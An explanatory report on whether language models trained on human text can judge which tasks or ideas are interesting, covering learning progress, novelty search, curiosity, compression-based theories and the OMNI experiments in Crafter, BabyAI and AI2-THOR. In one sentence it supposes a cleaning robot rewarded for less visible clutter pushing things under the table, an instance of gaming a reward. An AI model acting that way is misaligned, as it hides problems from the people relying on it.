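# Whether pretraining on human text gives language models a usable model of human interestingness

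## What it means for a language model to know what is interesting

Most AI systems learn tasks that people have picked for them. An open-ended system has no fixed final goal. Its designers want it to keep producing new and worthwhile tasks or artefacts, so it needs a way to choose what to try next. Since 2023, several research groups have used a language model to make that choice. They give the model a description of what a learning agent can already do and ask which tasks would be interesting to learn next. This assumes that a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has already learned what people find worth exploring.

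Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen can set itself any task. It learns to put a fork to the left of a plate, then slightly further left, then to do so with the knife turned round, then with a spoon in between. It could do none of these things before practising but can learn them all, so it never runs out of new tasks and never starts cooking. In *OMNI*, the paper that set out the premise this report examines, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) worry about such an agent getting "bogged down indefinitely with rearranging silverware".

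### Learnable but dull

In a space of endless tasks, most tasks drawn at random are far too hard for the agent, and practising them wastes its time. The usual remedy is to measure learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task, and to practise where it is high. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$LP(m,\pi_i,n) = P(m;\pi_{i+n}) - P(m;\pi_i)$$

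Here *m* is the task, *π<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's present policy (its way of choosing actions), *π<sub>i+n</sub>* is its policy after *n* more decisions about what to practise, and *P* is performance. The quantity is later performance minus present performance. It is zero for tasks the agent cannot yet learn and for tasks it has mastered. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) tracked an estimate of this quantity for agents playing Minecraft. The estimate rises when the agent starts to succeed more often, levels off while it improves steadily, and falls again once there is nothing left to learn.

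Zhang and colleagues built on that method. Their program keeps two running averages of the agent's success on each task, one slower than the other, and uses the gap between them as the measure. It enlarges the gap for tasks with low success rates, which are more likely to be new to the agent. It also ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, so a task the agent is forgetting can score as high as one it is learning.

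Learning progress doesn't take into account what the task is, so the fortieth arrangement of cutlery and the boiling of an egg get the same score if they have the same success curve. Ignoring the sign can make this worse, because an agent that gets worse at arrangement twelve while practising arrangement forty will be drawn back to arrangement twelve. Learning progress is good at filtering out tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but the remaining tasks still include endless small variations on things the agent can do.

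The missing quality is interestingness. Something is interesting if it seems worth exploring given what is already known, which roughly means that it is new enough and worthwhile enough. Prior knowledge matters because placing a fork beside a plate may be a perfectly good task the first time. Zhang and colleagues use much the same rough description and decline to make it exact, borrowing Justice Potter Stewart's line, "I know it when I see it."

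### Formulas for novelty and surprise

Researchers have been trying for decades to define interestingness exactly. The simplest proposal is to count how often the agent has met each thing and treat the least familiar as the most interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that when there are more possible objects than an agent could ever meet, the count depends entirely on how the program groups similar objects. The programmer therefore decides what counts as new before the agent starts. If the groups are too fine, the agent treats every position of a fork as a discovery, and if they are too coarse, it may miss something that matters.

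Novelty search replaces the count with a distance. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, scored each new behaviour *x* by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours among current and archived ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. They wanted novelty to stand in for stepping stones, results whose main value is the later results they make reachable. Stepping stones often look like steps backwards. Someone with their fingers stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them together before they can come out. A two-legged robot under novelty search earns its score at first by falling down in a different way, and only when it has used up the easy ways of falling does doing something new require it to stay upright. This worked. In their maze and walking experiments, search for novelty alone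 beat search that aimed at the goal.

Lehman and Stanley considered the objection that a search for novelty might wander forever, and answered that a robot's body and the laws of physics limit the number of possible behaviours. If the program records only where a walk ended, a vast number of different controllers count as the same behaviour. This answer works well for a robot in a maze but poorly for an agent that may attempt anything it can put into words, because trivial differences are then unlimited and a distance formula will reward them.

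A different family of formulas rewards surprise. The agent learns to predict what will happen next and seeks out places where its predictions fail. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents to seek prediction error alone, with no access to the score, in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. In at least 70% of the Atari games, these agents collected more points than an agent acting at random. Burda and colleagues suspect this is partly because game designers place novelty along the route they want players to take.

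Outside such designed worlds, the formula has a well-known defect called the noisy-television problem. A television showing random pictures is never predictable, so an agent that seeks prediction error should keep watching it indefinitely. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had made the same point with leaves moving in the wind. Burda and colleagues tested the problem by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent a button to change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after long enough training. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures the effect in a grid world where half the cells behave predictably and half emit pure noise. An agent chasing prediction error ended with an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved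 at random.

Prediction error fails as a measure of interestingness because it adds together two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates uncertainty that more experience would remove from randomness that no amount of data can remove. Measuring learning progress instead rules out the television, which is surprising but unlearnable, since nobody gets better at predicting noise. The cutlery would still score as interesting because it is learnable, even though it is trivial.

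*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that combines novelty with learnability. A system is open-ended to an observer if some later product is always harder to predict from what the observer knows now, and if seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict. Television noise fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned its statistics, while a television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition. But the definition needs a way of scoring the observer's predictions, and Hughes and colleagues say that interestingness enters through that choice, because the interesting features are the ones the observer decides are useful to learn about. The definition is precise, but it leaves the observer to judge what is interesting, so an observer who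 cares about millimetres of fork placement would have no objection to the kitchen agent.

Some programs that search for theorems use a short statement and a long proof as signs that a theorem is interesting. Gangloff (2026) notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that a routine calculation can have both, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

Optimisation makes this worse, because a formula can track interest quite well among the cases its designer had in mind and stop tracking it once a program searches for whatever scores highest. This is Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might push things under the table.

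### The premise

Zhang and colleagues concluded from this record that researchers should stop writing formulas for interestingness. People can recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and the 2023 paper notes that "humans naturally write about what they find interesting or boring". A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many purposes, has trained on a great deal of such writing. It should therefore have already learned the distinction, so a researcher can simply ask it which tasks are interesting. Zhang and colleagues call a foundation model used this way a model of interestingness. Their system combines it with learning progress, which is used to identify tasks the agent can learn, while the model is used to filter out dull ones.

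They expected Goodhart's law to apply here too, so that a program trained to produce tasks the model rates as interesting would eventually find tasks that get high ratings but don't interest people. They suggested supplementing the model with new human judgments.

A year later, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the premise with less caution, writing that because foundation models have trained on vast amounts of human data, "they capture human notions of interestingness". They cite the 2023 paper as support, and the claim matters to their argument because it helps explain why they think foundation models can steer an open-ended search towards things people care about. Yet the 2023 experiments chiefly measured how many tasks an agent learned, rather than whether the model judged interestingness as people do. In March 2026, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans'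 in a Self-Directed Learning Task* stated that nobody had yet validated the assumption by directly comparing the goals that models and people select.

The premise is also that this knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In this stage the model learns to predict human-written text piece by piece, and that text would include the remarks about what is fascinating and what is tedious. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It includes training on people's preferences between answers and, as Dharna and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) on skills such as mathematics and coding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making the models bigger. Because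 every stage shapes a current assistant's answer about whether a task is interesting, the quality of that answer does not by itself show whether pretraining supplied the knowledge.

### Three claims in one

"The model knows what is interesting" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Knowing what is interesting can mean recognising repetition. If an agent can already lay a fork beside a plate, the model labels laying the fork a centimetre further over as more of the same. This takes a decent grasp of what words mean and how kitchens work, and hardly any taste. It would be enough to stop the agent from spending its time on trivial variations of tasks it can already do.

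A stronger reading is that the model agrees with people about what is interesting. Given tasks that really differ from one another, it would favour the ones people favour, in roughly the same order. Testing this requires human judgments to compare with the model's, and a decision about whose judgments to use, since mathematicians and the general public may not enjoy the same problems. People also disagree among themselves, which limits how closely any predictor can be expected to match them. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and a modest score may be close to it.

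Knowing what is interesting can also mean being able to predict fruitfulness, which is what an idea or task later leads to, such as working results, new skills or further discoveries. Scientists prize this ability as part of research taste, the judgment about which problems to pursue and how to pursue them. Zhang and colleagues describe it in people when they write that "we can sense potential even when we don't precisely know where it leads". Herrmann and Schmidhuber base their whole account on it, treating interest as a forecast of future progress. But matching human judgments helps a model predict fruitfulness only to the extent that people can predict it themselves. A model could reproduce human enthusiasm perfectly, including its fashions, without being able to predict what will work, while one that predicts well could strike most people as having odd taste.

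Gangloff tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 that is well behind current ones, in ways that come close to all three. The model had to rate how significant working mathematicians would find a theorem.

To test repetition, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases, weakened versions and routine generalisations, of theorems that mathematicians had singled out. The judge put the real theorem first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% expected from guessing. To test agreement, Gangloff checked whether the judge rated theorems that mathematicians had marked, listed or named in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, above those they had not. Given one theorem of each sort from the same field, the judge ranked the pair correctly 76 to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 59% on a test closer to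 fruitfulness, which used the results in a paper that later papers went on to cite.

Part of that fall comes from moving from a tidy library to ordinary papers. Within ordinary papers, the judge matched the authors' choice of which results to state in the introduction 67% of the time, clearly better than it did on citations. Citations are a generous stand-in for fruitfulness, because a citation is itself a choice by another mathematician and may owe something to reputation. The authors were not much better than the judge at foreseeing citations. A predictor based on which results they put in the introduction and whether they labelled each one a theorem or something lesser ranked 62.5% of pairs correctly. The repetition score is odd, because spotting a dull variant sounds like the easiest of the three abilities. It probably is with cutlery, but telling a theorem from its special case can take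 real mathematical judgment.

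## Arguments that human text does or does not teach what is worth exploring

During pretraining, a language model learns only to predict the next piece of text, so any sense it develops of what is interesting must have helped it predict. There is a good argument that such a sense would help.

### What the text contains

People have limited time, so what they choose to write about, pass on, argue with or cite is evidence of what they thought deserved the effort. In some ways it is better evidence than a survey, where calling something fascinating takes almost no effort. Davis (1971), in *That's Interesting!*, an essay on why some social theories become famous, relied on the same evidence and counted a theory as interesting if it had circulated widely. Davis also listed the things people say when a claim bores them, such as "That's obvious" and "Who cares?" The internet is full of such remarks,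 usually next to whatever provoked them. To predict these remarks, a model has to learn something about which claims draw them.

The best part of the case is probably that text also contains hindsight. A history of computing explains what vacuum tubes were for and what people later built with them. A review article covers the past decade's ideas that later work built on, and sometimes the ones it dropped. Each citation links an idea to a later one that used it in some way. A model will predict this text better if it can tell which kinds of idea tend to be fruitful. So it could learn this directly, without relying on anyone's taste, and from far more cases than a researcher sees in a career.

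People also write for reasons that have little to do with interest. *When are theories (not) interesting?* (2017), a short appreciation of Davis's essay, says critically that many academic articles seem mostly to be "filling a gap in the literature". A large number of papers on a topic may show only that someone funded them. This weakens the argument from what people write more than the argument from how others respond, since a dull paper usually gets little response.

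### The comparison with common sense

The premise that human text teaches models what is interesting is plausible partly by analogy with common sense. People seldom write that a dropped cup falls, yet language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text, and Zhang and colleagues rely on it when they ask a model to choose tasks. If scattered remarks were enough to teach models common sense, they might also be enough to teach them what people find interesting.

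But common sense hardly changes, so texts from 1900 and from today agree that a dropped cup falls. Whether an idea is interesting depends on what its audience already believes. Davis gives the example of Vilfredo Pareto, who traced social phenomena to psychological roots before Freud did. Pareto's work reached America after Freud's, when Americans already expected explanations of that sort, and it attracted much less interest there. A model trained on text from before and after such a change in expectations learns both the excited and the bored reactions, and has to infer which applies now.

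People also discover mistakes about everyday objects such as cups within a day, while someone who is wrong about a research programme may need twenty years to find out. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the same difficulty for a machine that tries to learn which tasks will teach it something. Finding out whether a single task is useful can take a whole training run, and when performance improves, it is very hard to tell which of the many examples caused the improvement.

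Zhang and colleagues tell the model what the agent can already do, which partly accounts for the agent's changing knowledge. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that this remedy is limited because the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same while the agent explores, and only the text in the prompt changes. They give the example of SENSEI, an exploring agent whose standard of interestingness is set before it starts. They accept that a model's predictions can improve as observations accumulate in its prompt, but the improvement disappears when those observations no longer fit there. This is hardly a problem for a kitchen agent with a few hundred skills, but a system meant to run indefinitely needs some way to decide what to leave off the list of skills in the prompt.

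The comparison works best for spotting repetition, which is a matter of common sense. It gives much less reason to expect a model to predict which ideas will prove valuable.

### Interesting and wrong

Davis's essay is also the source of an awkward objection. It opens by denying that great theorists are great because their theories are true. According to Davis, an interesting theory contradicts something its audience takes for granted, and every example in the essay fits the form "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". For example, suicide looks like the act of an individual, but Émile Durkheim argued that it is more crucially a process characteristic of a society. When a theory confirms what people already think, they say "of course" and forget it. Truth has little to do with whether a theory is interesting, since people can go on finding it interesting after somebody has refuted it.

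If that is right, a model trained on human writing may have learned a rhetorical trick. Anyone can claim that X is really non-X, with or without evidence, and Davis wanted students to be taught to aim for this effect. A model that has learned the pattern might favour research ideas just because they are contrarian.

Davis argues that an interesting theory must bear on what its audience does as well as contradict what they believe, or they will answer "So what?" A false theory can still be fruitful if the people who set out to refute it find something better. Davis's evidence is fairly loose, because he chose theories that were famous, did not try to measure how interesting each one was, and left natural science for later investigation. The objection has little force for learning agents, because a task like "boil an egg" doesn't contradict anyone's beliefs, but it matters much more when a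 model is choosing among research ideas.

Davis also tried to turn the essay's catalogue of interesting claims into a system, but gave up, reporting that "the more systematic I tried to make it, the less interesting it became". Zhang and colleagues could have cited this remark in support of their argument.

### Failures that nobody wrote up

Text gives a lopsided record of which ideas turned out to be worth exploring, because people write up work that succeeded and mostly don't write up the rest. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes how Thomas Sheppard, as a student, worked for a company that made synthetic diamonds. The company threw out crystals that looked sub-par, but Sheppard kept analysing one batch because it was so odd. Normally such a batch is thrown out, and no one writes about it as a failure or a missed chance.

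Suppose 10 of 100 exciting ideas work out, and people write up all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures. Anyone who learns from the written record will find 10 successes in 15 accounts and conclude that two-thirds of exciting ideas work, when only a tenth do.

Even if many failures are never written down, a model trained on human text may still work as a filter, because a filter only needs to rank ideas. If failures go unrecorded at the same rate for every kind of idea, the kinds that succeed more often will still look better in print. The ranking goes wrong when some kinds of failure are less likely to be recorded than others. A failed clinical trial usually leaves some paperwork, but a hunch dropped after a week of tinkering leaves none, so tinkering will look more reliable than it is.

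A model could also learn from what people stop writing about. If people were excited about an idea in the 1990s and nobody has mentioned it since 2005, it probably didn't work, though it may have worked so well that people stopped remarking on it.

### Stepping stones that nobody recognised

Even if the record were complete, the people in it might still have been unable to tell which ideas would matter. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) argues that the stepping stones to a great achievement rarely resemble it. Early computers ran on vacuum tubes, which nobody had developed for computing. The microwave oven came from radar technology, after Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that a magnetron, the tube that produces the microwaves, had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Looking for important results doesn't help either, because the steps toward the most important discoveries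 may not seem important at the time.

The book grew out of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking which images would be the parents of the next batch. According to the research pages of the University of Central Florida, where Stanley then worked, he started from an alien face that another user had bred, hoping for more alien faces, and got a car. In another article from the university, he says that the most impressive images on the site were almost never what their makers had set out to produce.

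If nobody could predict that vacuum tubes would lead to computers, a model trained on what people wrote at the time couldn't have predicted it either. Later histories explain the connection, but they don't show which of today's technologies will lead to something similarly unforeseen.

However, it would be odd to count Stanley and Lehman as opponents of the premise, since both co-wrote *OMNI*. They object to judging a step by how much closer it seems to bring people to a fixed goal, and would rather people followed what is interesting. A judge looking for something interesting might well have kept the car that a judge looking for a better alien would have thrown away.

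Stanley and Lehman describe interesting ideas as the ones that open up new possibilities. By that definition, all interesting ideas are fruitful, and the difficulty is recognising them early. Stories about cars and chocolate bars can't show that people can do this, because they leave out the charming pictures and gadgets that led nowhere. Atomic Object's *A Review of "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned"* makes a related complaint that people have neither the time nor the resources to try every stepping stone, and that even after a robot has wandered out of a maze, a person has to recognise that getting out was the valuable part. De Vladar's review of the same book summarises its claim as being that stepping stones "cannot always be anticipated". This milder version allows for a judge that does somewhat better than chance, which may be enough for a filter.

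The book's argument against consensus is harder to answer. Stanley and Lehman think that people with different tastes who have to agree will settle on something that excites none of them, and that exploration goes better when people choose separately, as Picbreeder's users did. They suggest that some research money should go to proposals on which experts radically disagree. If a single language model makes every judgment about what is interesting, those judgments will reflect one taste, and perhaps a fairly average one. A designer could ask it to judge as various people would, or use several models, but models trained on much the same text may give similar judgments.

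### Interest as a forecast

Herrmann and Schmidhuber start from the everyday observation that people call a thing interesting when they suspect there is more to learn about it. They make this exact by treating learning as compression. Someone who spots the pattern in a list of numbers, for example, can replace the list with a short rule. How interesting something is then depends on how much shorter its description can be expected to get with more effort.

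Take a file containing the first million digits of π. A program that must finish almost at once can do no better than to contain all million digits and print them. With more time, a far shorter program will do, because it can calculate the digits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber write

$$K^r(x)$$

for the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* within *r* steps. Plotting this length against *r* gives the complexity-runtime profile of *x*. The line starts at about the length of the file and can only stay level or fall as *r* grows. Each fall is a breakthrough, a shorter description that was out of reach with less computation. For pure noise the line stays level.

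Because interest depends on what the learner already knows, Herrmann and Schmidhuber take the profile of the new object joined to a compressed record of the learner's past experience. The most interesting objects are those that also help the learner shorten its description of what it had already seen.

What they want to know is whether a line that has fallen before will fall again. They prove that for objects drawn from either of two standard theoretical distributions, the chance is roughly

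$$p \approx 2^{-(t-\hat m)}$$

where *t* is how far the search has got, *m̂* is where the last breakthrough came, and a smaller correction in the exponent is left out. Every further unit without a breakthrough halves the chance of another. The size and number of the earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, which is awkward for learning-progress methods, since these usually look at how large the recent improvement was.

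A laboratory can't use the theorem to decide when to give up. Its units are bits of complexity, and converting them into running time involves the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The answer also depends on which objects the learner is likely to meet. One of the two distributions favours short strings, and the other favours strings that short programs can produce. Expected further progress is much greater under the second, by a factor of about 2,500 if the present description is 100 bits longer than the point the search has reached. Under a third distribution, which also penalises slow programs, the chance of another breakthrough is about zero.

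Herrmann and Schmidhuber then checked the pattern on three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. The first rewrites strings of letters, the second updates a row of cells according to their neighbours (Rule 110), and the third is a tiny programming language called BF. They ran every program up to a certain length for up to 100,000 steps each, which came to about 120 million programs in the first system, 34 million in the second and 2.3 billion in the third. Where several programs produced the same output at different speeds, they could plot its actual profile. In all three systems, the average remaining progress fell towards zero as the time since the last progress grew.

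So impossible running times don't fully explain the pattern. But the outputs of tiny programs are very different from cooking or research, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the pattern to differ in richer subjects. In biology or meteorology, where each discovery tends to uncover new puzzles, they think a long record of progress should count for more than the date of the last success.

### What teaches a person need not teach a machine

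Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that using a language model to judge interest has worked in practice. They criticize *OMNI* for relying on what a human would want to learn next, because a machine with a different design and different knowledge may need to learn something else. For example, a robot that has never held a spoon, but whose language model was trained on every cookbook, would learn much more from spilling soup than from another recipe. Language models also have no special access to what they are about to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it unclear how well a language model could tell promising directions from dead ends in areas where humans have not yet developed intuitions.

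*OMNI* partly avoids the problem of different learners because it uses a learning-progress measure to determine what the agent can learn now. It still relies on the language model to predict whether a task will lead to anything worthwhile for that agent. Many practical uses will stay in settings people know well, such as kitchens, where the problem of uncharted areas doesn't arise. Outside those settings, the argument that human text teaches what is worth exploring requires signs of promise that carry over from one subject to another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that all general intelligences might eventually share a sense of what is interesting, but see no reason to assume that today's language models have it.

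Their theory forecasts progress from past progress, so it has no basis for a forecast about an idea that nobody has tried. They briefly discuss this, saying that a system with experience could expect more from a mathematical proof than from something that looks like noise, and that this amounts to choosing a better starting distribution. Training on human text is one way to get such expectations, so a language model might help. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that has been trying to peel an egg for a long time without success. Its zero learning progress and the theory's rule of thumb would both favor moving on. A language model told that the agent already handles intricate objects might reasonably recommend more attempts.

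### What agreement with people would be worth

If a model does rate ideas much as people do, a small calculation with illustrative numbers can show how much that would help in choosing what to work on. Suppose the model's scores correlate with human interest at 0.85, and human interest correlates with fruitfulness at 0.3.

The calculation makes two assumptions. All three scores are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and they are related in straight lines. And the model knows about fruitfulness only through human interest, so that its score adds nothing once the human rating is known. The correlation between the model's scores and fruitfulness is then

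$$0.85 \times 0.3 = 0.255$$

or about 0.26. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge choosing from 100 ideas gains that much. Any other judge gains the same figure multiplied by its correlation with fruitfulness.

| Who picks the best of 100 ideas | Correlation with fruitfulness | Average gain, in standard deviations |
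|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| People | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| A model that knows only human interest | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| A model that also has some hindsight | 0.41 | 1.0 |

Replacing people with the model lowers the result by only 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all of the shortfall arises because human interest is only weakly related to fruitfulness, and even a perfect imitation of human taste would reach only 0.75.

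The last row drops the second assumption. Suppose that among ideas people find equally interesting, the model's scores still correlate with fruitfulness at 0.3, because its training text described how similar ideas turned out. The correlation becomes

$$0.255 + 0.3\sqrt{1-0.85^2}\sqrt{1-0.3^2} \approx 0.41$$

and the model now chooses better than the people whose writing it learned from. It could also go the other way, if the model departs from human taste mostly in bad directions. Correlations of 0.85 and 0.3 are compatible with anything from −0.25 to 0.76 between the model's scores and fruitfulness. Even a very careful measurement of agreement with people therefore can't show whether a model picks fruitful ideas, unless someone also looks at how the ideas turned out.

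### Searching for whatever the judge likes

Under the original assumptions, choosing the best of 10,000 ideas instead of 100 raises the gain by only about a third of a standard deviation, from 0.64 to about 0.98. The model's score for the winner rises much more, from 2.5 standard deviations above average to almost 3.9.

This is a mild version of Goodhart's law, because it assumes that the relation between score and fruitfulness still holds at the extremes. That relation may not hold once people produce things for the sake of the score. Stanley and Lehman retell the story that people bred cobras when the British government in India paid a bounty for dead snakes. A filter that only sorts a fixed list of tasks is much safer, since those tasks were not designed to score well on it.

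Zhang and colleagues expected this problem in their own method and propose a remedy they call open-endedness with human feedback. Designers would start with a language model that already has some sense of what humans find interesting, have people evaluate its judgments, train it further on those evaluations, and repeat as needed. Zhang and colleagues expect the extra training to also help with skills the model knows little about and to let designers adapt it to a particular field. The idea follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, an earlier method that researchers had used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

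But a person watching a backflip can see within a second whether it worked, while someone rating a task can judge only whether it looks worth exploring. Their ratings could keep the model close to human taste without changing the 0.3 correlation between human interest and fruitfulness. Raising the model's correlation with fruitfulness much further would take feedback about what the tasks led to. In a simulated kitchen, a designer can get that feedback by letting the agent practise a task and counting the skills it picks up afterwards, but for research ideas the feedback takes as long as the research itself.

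## Experiments in which a model chooses what an agent practises

Zhang and colleagues trained some agents on tasks that a language model had picked as interesting and others without its help, then compared how many tasks each group learned. They ran this comparison in three simulated worlds, using GPT-3 and GPT-4. Those models are old now, but later teams have kept much of the design.

### How OMNI decides what to practise

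The program begins with the agent's success rates and corrects them for luck. Some tasks are easy to complete by accident, so Zhang and colleagues measure how often an agent that acts at random succeeds, and rescale the trained agent's rate:

$$t_{norm} = \frac{t_{eval} - t_{rdn}}{1 - t_{rdn}}$$

Here *t<sub>eval</sub>* is the trained agent's success rate and *t<sub>rdn</sub>* is the random agent's. If random actions succeed 20% of the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the corrected rate is 0.5. In a shorter trial without this correction, agents learned fewer tasks.

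The corrected rate feeds the program's two running averages. At each test of the agent, the fast average moves a tenth of the way towards the new rate, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. Before taking the gap between them, the program puts both through a function that stretches out differences among low success rates:

$$f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1 - 2p)} \qquad LP = |f(p_{fast}) - f(p_{slow})|$$

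A gap between 10% and 20% scores 0.19, while a gap between 80% and 90% scores only 0.015, so the same improvement counts about thirteen times as much on a task the agent has barely started to learn. The agent practises tasks with higher scores more often.

The language model comes in only after this. A loop sorts the tasks into two groups:

1. The program takes the task with the highest success rate among those it has not yet sorted, and puts it in the interesting group.
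2. It shows the language model the interesting group, described as tasks the agent does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting.
3. Any task the model calls uninteresting goes into the boring group.
4. The program repeats these steps until no tasks are left.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the agent might be best at collecting wood. That task goes into the interesting group, and the model marks collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring. Placing a table might be the next task to enter the interesting group.

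The model only rules tasks out, and the agent's own success rates determine the order of the rest, so the model never compares two interesting tasks to decide which is better. It could in principle rule out pointless tasks as well as repetitive ones, but the worlds where Zhang and colleagues tested this loop contain no pointless tasks. Every boring task in them is a variation on an interesting one.

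Finally, the program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose 5 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress. The share of practice that goes to the interesting ones changes from

$$\frac{5}{5 + 90} \approx 5\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{5}{5 + 90 \times 0.001} \approx 98\%$$

If the model mislabels one of the 90 repeats as interesting, that task takes up about a sixth of the agent's practice. Mislabelling an interesting task as boring does more harm, because the agent then hardly ever practises it.

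### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Crafter has a technology tree, in which an agent needs wood before it can make a pickaxe and a pickaxe before it can mine stone. Zhang and colleagues labelled as interesting the 15 of its 22 tasks that are unrelated to survival. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible tasks, which the program always records as failures.

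BabyAI is a small grid of rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each task is a chain of one to five instructions, which can be of four kinds: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. That makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks, most of them far too hard for the agent.

The third world, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, had a rather different design, but its results are easiest to read alongside those from the other worlds. All figures are medians over ten runs.

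| World | Tasks available | Success rate that counts as learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 1,128 | 20% | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | Unlimited | 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Choosing tasks at random is easy to beat in Crafter, since about 91% of the agent's practice then goes to impossible tasks. Comparing OMNI with learning progress alone is more useful, because the two differ only in the language model's filter. Agents learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with the filter and 9 without it. The ranking was the same in a smaller test with Crafter's monsters and hunger put back in.

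The filter also helped with the boring tasks. The OMNI agents learned about 68 repeats, compared with about 46 for learning progress alone, if the interesting tasks are subtracted from the totals. The OMNI agents hardly practised these repeats, but presumably an agent that has learned to mine iron can also mine it repeatedly. This is decent evidence about fruitfulness, in the modest sense of leading to later skills, because the time saved on repetition went into tasks that opened up others. However, Crafter's designers had built those dependencies into the tree.

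Some of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues called boring help an agent learn interesting ones. Crafter's harder tasks often require an agent to complete an easier one several times first, so an agent has reason to practise collecting more than one piece of wood. The filter cut that practice. This seems to have done no harm here, probably because practising the harder task includes the repeated step, but a filter that removes repetitive tasks can also remove some that lead to interesting ones.

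In BabyAI, the filter raised the number of tasks learned from 4 to 8 out of 1,364. The average success rate over all tasks stayed below 1% for every method.

### The rule was in the prompt

To test the model's judgments, Zhang and colleagues ran the same program with a hand-written list of interesting tasks, which they call an oracle, in place of the model. The list contains the 15 original tasks in Crafter and the four single-instruction tasks in BabyAI. They say they chose these tasks because agents should learn these building blocks first, and because the agents in the experiment never got far enough to need anything else.

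Agents with the language model did almost as well as agents with the oracle. Zhang and colleagues compared the two at four points in training on each measure, and all but one of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that foundation models "can capture key aspects of what humans typically find interesting".

The prompts make this less impressive. For Crafter, the prompt included three worked examples. In one, the agent can already collect wood, and the example labels collecting two or three pieces as uninteresting and making a stone sword as interesting. In another, the agent can make two iron pickaxes, so making one or three is uninteresting. The examples in the BabyAI prompt also included the reasoning that recombinations of things the agent can already do are not interesting, and that tasks with a new action are.

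The researchers chose a rule, used it to build the oracle, and put examples of it in the prompt. When GPT-3 agreed with the oracle, it mainly showed that it could follow a pattern from a few examples. It still had to apply the pattern to tasks that weren't in the examples, which takes some understanding of words. But the only human judgment involved was the researchers' own opinion of which tasks are dull. That opinion is sensible, and people's intuitive judgments about a task like "collect 7 wood" are unlikely to vary much, so they are a poor test of whether a model shares people's taste in anything harder.

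### Other kinds of repetition

Two further experiments in Crafter are more informative because their boring tasks match the examples less closely. Each run lasted 30 million steps instead of 100 million.

The first added all 105 pairs of interesting tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", to the boring group. The worked examples in the Crafter prompt include no such pairs, so the model appears to have inferred that doing two familiar tasks in a row adds little novelty. Agents learned 67 tasks with learning progress alone, 96 with the model and 101 with the oracle. With either the model or the oracle, they learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks.

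Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the language model's judgement of what is interesting with a much simpler test of similarity between task descriptions. A sentence-embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard clustering program groups the descriptions, and any task in the same group as one the agent already has counts as boring.

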